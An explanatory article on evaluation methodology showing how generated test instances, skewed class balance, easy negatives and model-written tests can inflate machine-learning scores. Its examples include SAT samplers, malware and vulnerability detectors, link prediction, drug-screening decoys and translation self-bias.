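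A similar argument shows that the generated task isn't NP-hard. If it were, a program could translate any formula into an instance that the sampler can produce, with the same answer. An unsatisfiable formula would become a "no" instance, and the coin flips that lead the sampler to produce that instance would prove the formula unsatisfiable, so NP would again equal coNP.

This second result depends on the strict definition of NP-hard, in which each formula translates into a single instance. A looser definition lets a program run a solver on many instances and combine the answers. The sampler might be unable to produce some of those instances, so no coin flips would prove their labels, and the argument would fail.

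The main idea predates its use in machine learning and comes from Sanchis's work on test cases for conventional algorithms, *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems* (1990). Sanchis proved that, unless NP equals coNP, no polynomial-time machine that makes arbitrary choices instead of flipping coins can produce exactly the unsatisfiable formulas. A sampler becomes such a machine when each coin flip is treated as a choice, so the first result follows almost at once for problems like SAT. Yehuda and colleagues credit Sanchis for this. They added the result about the difficulty of the generated task, extended the argument to all NP-hard problems, and explained what it means for training and test data.

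### An extreme case

They also describe a problem for which every fast generator would produce a nearly worthless test. It starts from a set of strings, called L₁, that fast programs almost never output. The new problem puts one extra bit in front of a string:

| First bit | Rest of the string | Answer | How often a fast generator produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not in L₁ | Yes | Can be often |
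| 1 | In L₁ | No | Almost never |
| 0 | Not in L₁ | No | Can be often |
| 0 | In L₁ | Yes | Almost never |

A model that reads only the first bit would score close to 100% on a test from any generator, if the strings are long enough.

To build L₁, Yehuda and colleagues imagine a program that picks a generator at random from a growing list and runs it. Given slightly more than polynomial time, this program can imitate every fast generator. Itsykson and co-workers proved in 2016 that a still slower program can produce strings that the first program almost never produces, and those strings make up L₁.

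The example matters only if L₁ is also NP-hard, which Yehuda and colleagues have not shown. The proof in their supplement shows only that fast programs rarely generate members of L₁, and this seems to conflict with NP-hardness. If L₁ were NP-hard, a program could plant a solution in a formula, translate the formula, and get a member of L₁ every time. The two properties seem compatible only if the translation shrinks nearly all planted formulas to very short strings. Until someone proves that L₁ is NP-hard, the example is best read as an illustration of how badly a generator could fail. Yehuda and colleagues conjecture that many NP-hard problems have a milder version of this fault. The length and negation clues in real generators are better evidence for that conjecture than L₁ is.

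### Does the assumption still hold?

Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, a program could check any no answer by solving the instance itself, so NP and coNP would be equal too. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic had proved an algebraic analogue in November, described in the same blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but that result concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials.

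A related conjecture did fall in 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. In October, OpenAI published a proof that this is false. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the proof gives an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time, apart from a factor that is polynomial in the size of the formula, is

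$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from polynomial. Fortnow adds that the algorithm applies to SAT with clauses of fixed length, not to NP problems in general. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example.

This doesn't settle whether NP equals coNP. A full record of the new algorithm running on an unsatisfiable formula proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, but the record can be almost exponentially long. The theorem about samplers assumes only that some unsatisfiable formulas have no proof of polynomial length, and the refutation doesn't contradict that.

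The new algorithm won't speed up labelling either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Some researchers have discussed whether a variant could help in practice, but Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that none will ever beat CDCL, a standard method in practical SAT solvers.

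Even if NP and coNP turned out to be equal, test builders would gain little. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, so a fast generator could produce any of them. It would write a random formula and a random string, then output the formula if the string proved it unsatisfiable and a standard contradiction otherwise. But a random string is hardly ever a valid proof, so nearly all the output would be the same contradiction.

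### How much do the missing instances matter?

That generator is useless because completeness requires only that each instance can appear, not that it appears with a sensible frequency. Allowing a tiny error rate would let any fast generator satisfy this requirement. Suppose that once in 10¹⁶ runs, the generator outputs a completely random instance and labels it by flipping a coin. Every instance can now appear with its correct label. The theorem no longer applies, because it assumes the labels are always right, but a test set of any practical size would almost certainly be unchanged.

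The effect on a score depends on how often the missing instances occur in the target distribution. Suppose they make up a share ε of it, and the generator produces all the others in the right proportions. If $A_{\text{missing}}$ is the model's accuracy on the missing instances, then

$$A_{\text{target}} = (1-\varepsilon)A_{\text{test}} + \varepsilon A_{\text{missing}},$$

$$\text{inflation} = A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{target}} = \varepsilon\,(A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{missing}}) \le \varepsilon.$$

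If 1% of the target is missing, the score is at most one percentage point too high, even if the model gets every missing instance wrong. The theorem shows that some instances are missing but doesn't determine the missing fraction, ε, for any particular use. It could be negligible for one company's formulas and large for another's.

Wrong proportions can inflate a score far more than this, even when the generator can produce every instance. In the invented example of short and long instances, both distributions contained every combination of length and label, but the score was still inflated by 35 points.

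Researchers who build solvers have raised the same doubt. *MIP-GNN* (2022), which trains a neural network to guide a conventional optimisation program, cites the theorem but finds its practical implications unclear, since real instances are rarely the worst possible. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) supports fast generators more directly, with one that builds formulas with certified labels, without running a solver, and matches them to the structure of benchmark formulas. This was orders of magnitude faster than labelling with a solver, and networks trained on the data performed better.

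The theorem applies to that kind of generator because a certificate that a program can check quickly is a short proof. The generator may still be useful for producing training data. If a network trained on its output does well on real formulas that a solver has labelled, the missing instances evidently did little harm to its performance on those formulas. A high score on more output from the same generator would be much weaker evidence of that.

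### Generated instances can still be hard

Yehuda and colleagues call the generated task strictly easier than the original problem. This is true in the sense that the generated task can't be NP-hard, but it could still be too hard for any known method. Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999), in *Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, explain how generating can be easier than solving. A generator needs answers only for the instances it makes, while a solver must handle instances from outside. One of their examples is prime factorization.

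Suppose a generator multiplies two random 1,000-bit primes, and the test question is whether the middle binary digit of the smaller prime is 1. The generator can read the label directly from the primes, which are also a short proof of the answer, whether it is yes or no. Given only the product, the obvious way to answer is to factor it. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on ordinary computers being unable to do that in any reasonable time.

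Planted formulas can be hard for a similar reason. A *one-way function* is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. If one does, a generator can choose a secret input, calculate the output, and write a formula whose solutions each encode an input that gives that output. The secret input is the planted solution, and any fast program would usually fail to find it or any other solution. These formulas are all satisfiable, so they can test whether a model finds solutions but not whether it can tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

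So a test builder can't use the theorem to determine whether a generated set is easy. Running several conventional solvers and some very simple models on it is far more informative.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the query containment network scored 94.2% on augmented pairs and less on the other tests. It is about instances that grow without limit, and the queries in that experiment were small. The generator also wasn't strictly efficient, because a theorem prover labelled the seeds, which can take exponential time. The proof would still work if the seeds were a fixed list, because a checker could store the same list with its labels. But a generator that keeps drawing and solving new seeds can eventually produce any instance that the seed distribution allows. The experiment is therefore separate evidence that generated data can mislead.

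### Labelling a test set takes far less work

Yehuda and colleagues state that their result is about data and doesn't limit what a neural network could learn. It also applies only to generators that supply labels. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model can propose a delivery route and receive a reward based on the route's length, so nobody needs to know the best route. The theorem doesn't rule out slow labelling either, though Yehuda and colleagues consider it impractical for large training sets. Their own model was trained on 15 million pairs.

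A test needs far fewer labels. For n independent test instances and a true accuracy of p, the usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is widest at p = 0.5, so a margin of one percentage point requires at most

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} \approx 9{,}604$$

labels. If the accuracy is around 90%, about 3,460 are enough. The chip company's 4,000 formulas give a margin of at most 1.5 points. The number depends on the precision that the evaluator wants, not on how many instances exist or how large the model is.

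The table shows how long one processor would take to label a test set and a training set.

| Solver time per label | 9,604 test labels | 15 million training labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 27 hours | 4.8 years |
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 1,700 years |
| 24 hours | 26 years | 41,000 years |

Labelling is easy to split between processors. With 100 of them, the test set takes 16 minutes at ten seconds a label and four days at an hour a label. The training set takes 17 days at ten seconds a label, which is slow but possible, and 17 years at an hour. So for a wide range of problems, a solver can label a test set, but not a training set, in a practical amount of time. Yehuda and colleagues, for example, used a solver to label 250,000 of the larger query pairs and the complete set of short ones for their tests.

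This suggests using a fast generator for the training data, despite any gaps and clues in it, and a solver to label a test set drawn from the target distribution. A model that has learned the generator's quirks instead of the problem should score worse on this test. An evaluator who tests on generated labels just because the training data needed them loses this check to save perhaps a day of computing.

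The test set needs about 1,560 times fewer labels than the training set, but this is not enough to make labelling much larger formulas practical. If a solver's time doubles with every ten variables added, the same amount of computing could label test formulas with only about 106 more variables than the training formulas. Labelling a single formula with 200 more variables than one that takes ten seconds would take about four months. Labelling the whole test set at that size would take 32 years, even with 100 processors.

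When formulas are too hard for the solver, an evaluator can still check any satisfying assignment that a model finds. Checking "unsatisfiable" answers is harder. The model could supply proofs, but if NP and coNP differ, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof. The evaluator can measure how accuracy changes across sizes that the solver can handle, but predicting accuracy at larger sizes is guesswork. Richardson and Sabharwal's T5 model did well on problems with up to 12 variables but little better than chance on hard ones with 50, and a test that stopped at 12 would have given little warning of that.

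## Setting the class balance and choosing the negative examples

Even if a solver can label every test instance, the evaluator still has to decide how many should be positive and where the negatives should come from. Random formulas near the satisfiability threshold are already about half positive. But many models are built to detect something rare, such as the few malicious apps in an app store or the few molecules in a large library that bind to a protein. For these tasks, test builders often collect the positives first and then choose the negatives.

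A test set's *prevalence*, which is its share of positives, may differ from that of the target distribution, or its negatives may be easier to reject than those that occur in practice. An evaluator can often correct for a difference in prevalence afterwards with some arithmetic, but correcting for easy negatives requires replacing them.

### How prevalence changes precision

*Recall* is the share of positive instances that the model flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of negative instances that it flags by mistake. *Precision* is the share of flagged instances that really are positive. If R is the recall, F the false positive rate and π the prevalence, then

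$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose a model has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and runs on 100,000 instances.

| Prevalence | Positives found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The model behaves the same way in every row, but its precision is 93 percentage points higher on test data that is half positive than in use where one instance in 1,000 is positive.

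Accuracy, by contrast, can look high when positives are rare. At a prevalence of one in 100, always answering "no" is 99% accurate. The model in the table is only 95% accurate, although it finds nearly all the positives and the "no" rule finds none. An accuracy score, like the one on the complete set of short query pairs, is therefore hard to interpret without the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

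### Which measures carry over

Recall and the false positive rate don't change with prevalence, as long as the mix of instances within each class stays the same. This is also true of AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative, and of balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes.

Precision, accuracy and F1 all change with the class balance. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Its trivial baseline, the score of a model that flags everything, is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of instances that are positive. This baseline is 0.67 when half the instances are positive and 0.02 when one in 100 is.

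Every measure of how well a model separates the classes can change with the kind of negative in the test set, because it depends on which negatives could cause false alarms. Recall stays the same if the model's threshold does, but it ignores negatives, so a model that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

Suppose a model always ranks a true item above an easy negative, but ranks it above a hard negative only half the time. If hard negatives make up 2% of the pool of negatives, the AUC with negatives drawn at random is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. With only hard negatives, it is 0.50, no better than chance.

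Neither number gives a good idea of what a user would experience. Suppose the model has to find one true item among 1,000 random negatives. About 20 of the negatives are hard, and about 10 of those rank above the true item, so the user would find it in roughly 11th place. That is disappointing for an AUC of 0.99 but far better than chance.

### Malware tests with too much malware

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detecting Android malware were inflated because some tests contained an unrealistic share of malware and some let models train on apps newer than the test apps. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018.

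They took 10% as the realistic share of malware, since estimates ranged from about 6% to 16%. The table gives F1 scores for Drebin, a classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. "Random" means that the training and test apps came from the same years. "By date" means that the training apps came from 2014 and the test apps from later years.

| Malware in training | Split | Test with 90% malware | Test with 10% malware |
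|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Random | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 90% | By date | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 10% | Random | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 10% | By date | 0.53 | 0.47 |

For the model trained mostly on malware, correcting the test's class balance lowered F1 by 0.43, and correcting the time order lowered it by 0.18. For the model trained on 10% malware, correcting the balance lowered F1 by only 0.06, and correcting the time order lowered it by 0.38. So how much a wrong class balance inflates F1 depends heavily on how readily the model labels examples as malware.

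The scores also allow a rough estimate of the error rates. Kan and colleagues changed the test balance by removing harmless apps at random, which should leave recall and the false positive rate about the same. If so, the date-ordered scores imply that the model trained on 90% malware had a recall of about 68% and a false positive rate of about 20%. Its precision would then be 97% on the test with 90% malware and 27% on the realistic one. The other model flagged far fewer apps, with a recall of about 36% and a false positive rate of about 2%.

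Each use needs its own estimate of the malware share, because 10% wouldn't be right everywhere. Kan and colleagues note, for example, that most web addresses involved in software downloads are malicious, so malware can even be the majority class.

The choice of harmless apps matters too. If they come from a different period than the malware, a model can learn to tell old apps from new ones by the system functions they call. Kan and colleagues avoided this, but they counted an app as harmless only if no antivirus program flagged it, and as malware only if at least four did. This left out the roughly 9% of apps flagged by one to three programs. Those are probably among the hardest to classify, so even the score of 0.47 may be somewhat higher than the model would get on apps from a real app store.

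### Telling vulnerable code from its fix

Both errors have occurred in tests of models that look for security flaws in code. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced PrimeVul, a dataset whose test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones. A model that always answered "harmless" would be 97.3% accurate on this test set. They fine-tuned five code models on PrimeVul and, separately, on an older dataset called BigVul, and none of the ten resulting models was that accurate on PrimeVul's test set.

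One of them, StarCoder2, had an F1 of 0.68 when trained and tested on BigVul. The same model scored 0.03 on PrimeVul, and a version trained on PrimeVul scored 0.18. Class balance can't fully explain this drop, because BigVul had other faults. Only 25% of its "vulnerable" labels were correct in a manual check, and 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its test set were copies of training functions.

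Ding and colleagues recommend choosing a tolerable false positive rate, such as 0.5%, and reporting the share of vulnerabilities that the model misses at that rate. The version of StarCoder2 trained on PrimeVul missed 90%. In a test of this size, that means finding about 72 vulnerable functions while raising up to 126 false alarms. A developer can judge the model much better from these counts than from an accuracy of 97%.

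They also built a test that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, where the two share at least 80% of their text. As with the paired formulas, the model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. StarCoder2 did so for 2.3% of pairs.

More recent models do better, but the choice of measure still matters a lot. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 language models on 1,000 such pairs. The table shows four of the models and two ways of answering that ignore the code.

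| Method | Both right | Both flagged | Both wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Flip a coin each time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have nearly the same F1 as a model that flags every function, although Grok classified both functions in a pair correctly more than twice as often as GPT-5.2. Across six benchmarks and seven models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair, but only 0.16 with how often it got both right.

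The share of pairs with both answers right can also mislead, since only three of the 68 models beat a coin flip by that measure. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of pairs with both answers wrong. A coin flip then scores zero, Qwen3-8B 9.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 15.8% and Grok 4.3 21.7%. Thirty-seven models had scores statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Near-identical negatives are a good way to test whether a model responds to the flaw itself, but they can still contain other clues to the label. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activations ranked the vulnerable version first in 78% of pairs matched for length. However, its signal tracked code that patches add, so it may have learned what patches look like.

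The labels can also be unreliable. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) notes that whether a function makes a program vulnerable often depends on how the rest of the program calls it, which a test of isolated functions doesn't show. *VulValidate* (2026) used language-model agents to check 35,849 "vulnerable" labels from three datasets, including PrimeVul, by running the code. The agents confirmed 20,510, corrected 6,819 and couldn't settle the other 8,520. When a safe function is labelled vulnerable, a model that correctly classifies it as safe is marked wrong.

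A company scanning its own code will mostly see functions that have nothing to do with a recent fix, so it can't predict how many false alarms it will get from a score on pairs. The dataset in *Beyond the Diff* (2026) supports testing both with the natural class imbalance and on pairs. Reporting both results makes sense because they measure different things.

### Random negatives in link prediction

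Link prediction means predicting which nodes in a network will connect, such as which users will become friends. Almost all possible pairs are unconnected, so the easiest way to get negative examples is to pick pairs at random. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023) found that almost none of the random negative pairs in three standard benchmarks shared a neighbour. A model can reject pairs with no shared neighbour using little information about the network.

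On a network of academic citations, predicting links by counting common neighbours gave a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank over the true links) of 0.74 against random negatives. Li and colleagues designed a harder test, HeaRT, in which each negative shares one node with the true link and looks plausible according to several simple rules. *Mixture of Link Predictors on Graphs* (2024) reports that counting common neighbours scores 0.17 on that test.

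Negatives that share a node with the true link make the test more realistic, since a friend recommender has to choose among candidates for one particular user. *TGSBM* (2026) reports that simple rules score below 0.10 on HeaRT, while its own neural network leads on one small citation network with 0.17. HeaRT uses rules of this kind to pick its negatives, which partly explains the rules' low scores. The result is fair evidence that the network does more than apply those rules, but we can't infer much from the size of its lead about how the two would compare on an ordinary list of candidates.

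In networks that change over time, a model can take another shortcut by predicting that past links will recur. This works because people often email the same colleagues and play the same songs, while a random pair has usually never interacted. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a baseline called EdgeBank that makes this prediction from a stored list of past links. It did surprisingly well against random negatives. When they switched to harder negatives, such as pairs that had interacted before but not at the time in question, the neural models' scores fell and their ranking changed.

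Yu and Ha (2026) separated the effect of memory from the rest of the task in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*. Their test data includes LastFM, a record of which songs people play. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of one model, CRAFT-R, when it had to pick the song a user played next from among 20 others.

| | Others played before | Others never played before |
|---|---|---|
| Next song played before | 0.404 | 0.957 |
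| Next song new to the user | 0.059 | 0.345 |

Random guessing would score about 0.17. The model was nearly perfect when the right answer was the only song the user had played before, and far worse than guessing when it was the only new one. A test with randomly chosen wrong answers usually resembles the first case, because users had played 82% of their next songs before, compared with 12% of random songs. A rule that only checks whether the user has played a song before would have an AUC of 0.85.

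Memory is still a legitimate clue, since people do replay songs. But the high score hides how poorly the model chooses between two familiar songs or two new ones.

Negatives drawn only from a user's history create the opposite shortcut, because any unfamiliar song must then be the right answer. Yu and Ha show that the problem is general. If p(v) is the probability that the user plays song v next, and q(v) is the probability that the test builder's sampler picks v as a negative, then the best possible strategy ranks songs by

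$$\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Suppose a user plays song A next with probability 0.4 and song B with probability 0.2. If the sampler picks A as a negative example five times as often as B, a model gets the best score by ranking B above A, which is the wrong recommendation. For this reason, *StreamTab* (2026) treats the choice of sampler as part of the task definition.

Drawing negatives uniformly avoids this distortion, but a small sample can still hide differences between models. A song that ranks tenth among 1,000 would rank first against 20 random negatives about 83% of the time. On LastFM, with 20 negatives, CRAFT, a simpler version of CRAFT-R, beat DyGFormer by 0.428 to 0.416. When both models ranked every song, DyGFormer led by 0.081 to 0.064.

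Yu and Ha recommend ranking every candidate wherever the full list is known. This took less than 6 milliseconds per prediction for lists of up to 991 candidates, though it may be impractical for lists of millions.

### Decoys in drug screening

Drug researchers use models to rank molecules by how likely they are to bind to a particular protein. Because reliable binding data are scarce, many tests combine known binders with *decoys*, molecules the test builder presumes don't bind. The widely used DUD-E collection covers 102 proteins and has over a million decoys. Its builders matched the decoys to the binders on simple physical properties. To avoid including real binders among the decoys, they kept only the quarter of candidates least similar in structure to each binder.

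Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks on three-dimensional images of molecules in a protein. The average AUC was 0.98, and it was still 0.98 when they replaced the protein with a single dummy atom. The networks could evidently separate binders from decoys without any information about the protein.

This could be because molecules that bind to the same protein tend to resemble one another, or because the decoys might share traces of how the builders selected them. To isolate the second effect, Chen and colleagues took networks trained without protein information and tested them on proteins with different functions. The AUC averaged 0.62 with DUD-E's decoys and 0.50 when known binders of other proteins served as decoys, so the original decoys did contain a clue that worked across proteins. On the protein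 that a network had trained for, changing the decoys lowered the AUC only from 0.98 to 0.93, so the resemblance between binders probably mattered more there.

The negative examples in a later collection, LIT-PCBA, are molecules that laboratory tests found not to bind. This makes screening look much harder. *PLANET v2.0* (2026) compared several methods on LIT-PCBA, and the best had an average AUC of 0.61.

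Real negatives didn't prevent other faults, though. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, found 2,491 non-binders in both the training and validation sets, treating molecules that differ only in three-dimensional arrangement as the same. They also scored each test molecule by its similarity to the closest binder in the training set. This method involves no learning, yet its median *enrichment* was 4.15, meaning that the top 1% of its ranking contained 4.15 times as many binders as a random 1% would. Two advanced neural models had the same median.

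Huang and colleagues conclude that this undermines nearly all published results on LIT-PCBA. The duplicates are a clear fault, but the tie is weaker evidence because the neural models averaged somewhat higher (4.7 and 5.2, compared with 4.3) and all these figures are noisy. For one protein with only six binders in the validation set, finding a single binder in the top 1% raises the enrichment from 0 to 16.7. *Benchmarking Single-Pose Docking, Consensus Rescoring, and Supervised ML on the LIT-PCBA Library* (2026) still uses the collection and describes it as unbiased.

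Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of decoys affects a model's score in *TopU-LBVS*. They trained ten models for each of seven proteins and tested each model twice, with the same binders and 40 decoys per binder, changing only which decoys they used. The average enrichment in the top 1% was 21.2 with random decoys and 5.5 with decoys that closely resembled the binders. Enrichment was higher with random decoys in 67 of the 70 comparisons.

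The choice of decoys also changed which model scored highest. On random decoys, the best model was a graph neural network combined with chemical fingerprints, which list the small structures in a molecule. It scored 26.8 on random decoys but 5.2 on the hard ones. A much simpler method that used only fingerprints scored 25.5 on random decoys and 8.6 on the hard ones, where it ranked first.

The difference between the score of 21.2 with random decoys and 5.5 with hard decoys is not all inflation. Zhou and colleagues searched for decoys that were barely distinguishable from binders on standard chemical features, then discarded any set that a simple classifier could still separate from the binders. Companies don't assemble their molecule libraries that way. *Efficient decoy selection to improve virtual screening using machine learning models* found that randomly chosen decoys behaved most like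 confirmed non-binders. The random score is probably more relevant to a first pass through a large library, and the hard score is probably more relevant after an earlier filter has removed the obvious non-binders.

Difficulty and prevalence are also hard to set separately. Zhou and colleagues say that their ratio of 1 to 40 isn't an estimate of how often real screens find binders. Adding many more decoys would often have required accepting easier ones, which would have changed what the test measures.

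### When a balanced test is good enough

Balanced tests need far fewer labels when positives are rare. If one instance in 1,000 is positive, a random sample needs about a million labels to include 1,000 positives, while a balanced test that starts from known positives needs 2,000. Balance also makes chance performance obvious, because any method that ignores the input is 50% accurate on average. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) uses accuracy as its main measure on balanced pairs of functions for this reason. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.67 but an accuracy of only 50%.

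An evaluator can use a balanced test to estimate precision in the target distribution if the positives and negatives are each a fair sample of their class in that distribution. The estimate combines the recall and false positive rate measured on the test with the real prevalence. This fails if the negatives are unusually easy or hard, and a pair of near-identical functions is unusually hard by design.

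Balanced accuracy can also favour the wrong model. Suppose model X has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, while model Y has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On a balanced test, X's accuracy is 95% and Y's is about 90%. But if one instance in 1,000 is positive, X raises about 53 false alarms for every positive it finds, and Y raises fewer than two. Most people who have to check the alarms by hand would prefer Y.

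A small balanced test may have too few negatives to measure a model's false positive rate accurately. If a model flags none of 1,000 negatives, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If its recall is 95% and the prevalence is one in 1,000, its precision could then be anywhere from 24% to 100%. If it flags none of 100,000 negatives, the lower end rises to 97%. A test for something rare should therefore include many more negatives than positives. At this prevalence, a test with 1,000 positives and 100,000 negatives needs only about a tenth as many labels as a random sample with the same number of positives.

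## Tests written by language models and tests of language models

Writing 100,000 negative examples by hand is rarely practical, so test builders often ask a language model to write the items. This saves most of the work but makes the generator harder to inspect. Someone who suspects that a SAT generator makes its negatives too long can read the rules in its code, but a language model has no such rules to read because its output depends on what its training made likely.

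### Typical items, easy items and wrong labels

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin et al., 2026) uses a dataset about cats to explain how items written by a language model cluster. If a model generates examples of cats without a plan, most will be typical and unusual kinds will be missing. In the paper's system, Simula, a model first writes a tree of categories, such as domestic cats and then individual breeds, and the generator samples from its branches. An evaluator can measure coverage as the share of categories at each level that appear in the data. But if the model leaves big wild cats out of the tree, the generator won't produce them, and coverage measured on that tree will still look complete.

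Generated items can also follow all the instructions and still be too easy, so checking that they are valid is not enough. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two human-written reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. After several rounds of prompt revision, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions met the original guidelines. Language researchers who compared edited passages and questions generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones. But the human edits were harder for the language models being tested, and the ranking of those models differed between the two versions.

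Small pilots can mislead too. Before the larger check, the final prompt for quantity questions had produced 16 valid questions out of 16. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of valid questions as low as 83%.

If the model also supplies the answers, its mistakes become errors in the test. Suppose a model labels a yes-or-no test and gets 10% of the labels wrong. A second model is also wrong on 10% of items, but its errors are unrelated to the first model's. The second model matches the label when both are right (81% of items) or both are wrong (1%), so it scores 82%. The first model would score 100% on its own labels, 18 points higher, even though the two are equally accurate. A related model that shares some of the first model's errors would probably score between the two.

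### Models that come first on their own tests

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of advantage in translation. Three models each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded the translations of it. The table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

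| Model that wrote and graded the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative value means the model ranks higher on its own test. Self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude.

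They then kept the model-written texts but had an independent program grade the translations. The self-bias shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09, so most of Claude's advantage seems to have come from the grading, and most of GPT-4.1's from the texts. The texts were less varied than human ones, and 22.3% of Gemini's contained heavy repetition. Asking a model to write a reference translation along with each text made the texts easier for it to translate, much as the forward generator for integrals kept only problems that SymPy could solve.

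These were mostly languages in which the models write poorly. In widely used languages, all three translated almost perfectly, which left little room to measure a bias. Xu and colleagues also found self-bias in open-ended chat. *Silencer* (2025) reports that self-bias has several causes when a model writes the benchmark, so changing the grader is unlikely to remove all of it.

A model's style can cause a different problem when only one class comes from a model. Suppose someone tests a false-news detector on false articles written by a language model and true articles from newspapers. The detector could score well by recognising the model's style, then miss falsehoods written by people. This is plausible because, in the translation study, each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they did the other models' texts. A better test would include true and false articles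 from both people and models and report a score for each of the four groups. The detector's precision in use would still depend on how common false articles are.

### Synthetic queries and judgments in search

Search engines are tested similarly, with a set of queries and a judgment of how relevant each result is. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied a collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Of its 82 queries, 51 came from people, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5. Human experts and GPT-4 both judged the results on a four-point scale.

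The synthetic queries tended to be longer, and GPT-4 was on average about 0.28 points more lenient than the experts. Rahmani and colleagues separated several effects with a regression on 5,740 scores. MAP and NDCG run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system puts relevant results near the top.

| Effect on a system's score | MAP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges the results instead of people | +0.069 | +0.207 |
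| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.030 | +0.059 |
| Extra effect of GPT-4's judging if the system uses GPT | +0.032 | +0.018 (not significant) |
| Extra effect of GPT-4's judging if the system uses GPT and T5 | −0.027 | +0.003 (not significant) |

The regression lets the effect of GPT-4's judging vary with query length and other properties, so +0.069 and +0.207 aren't averages over all queries. The evidence that GPT-4's judgments raise scores in general is still much stronger than the evidence that they favour related systems. The extra benefit to GPT-based systems was significant on only one measure, and systems that combined GPT with T5 lost a little on that measure.

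Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems. If every system gains about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the scores don't show how well any system serves real users. Their evidence comes from one collection with only 31 synthetic queries, and the results in translation show that rankings can change too.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

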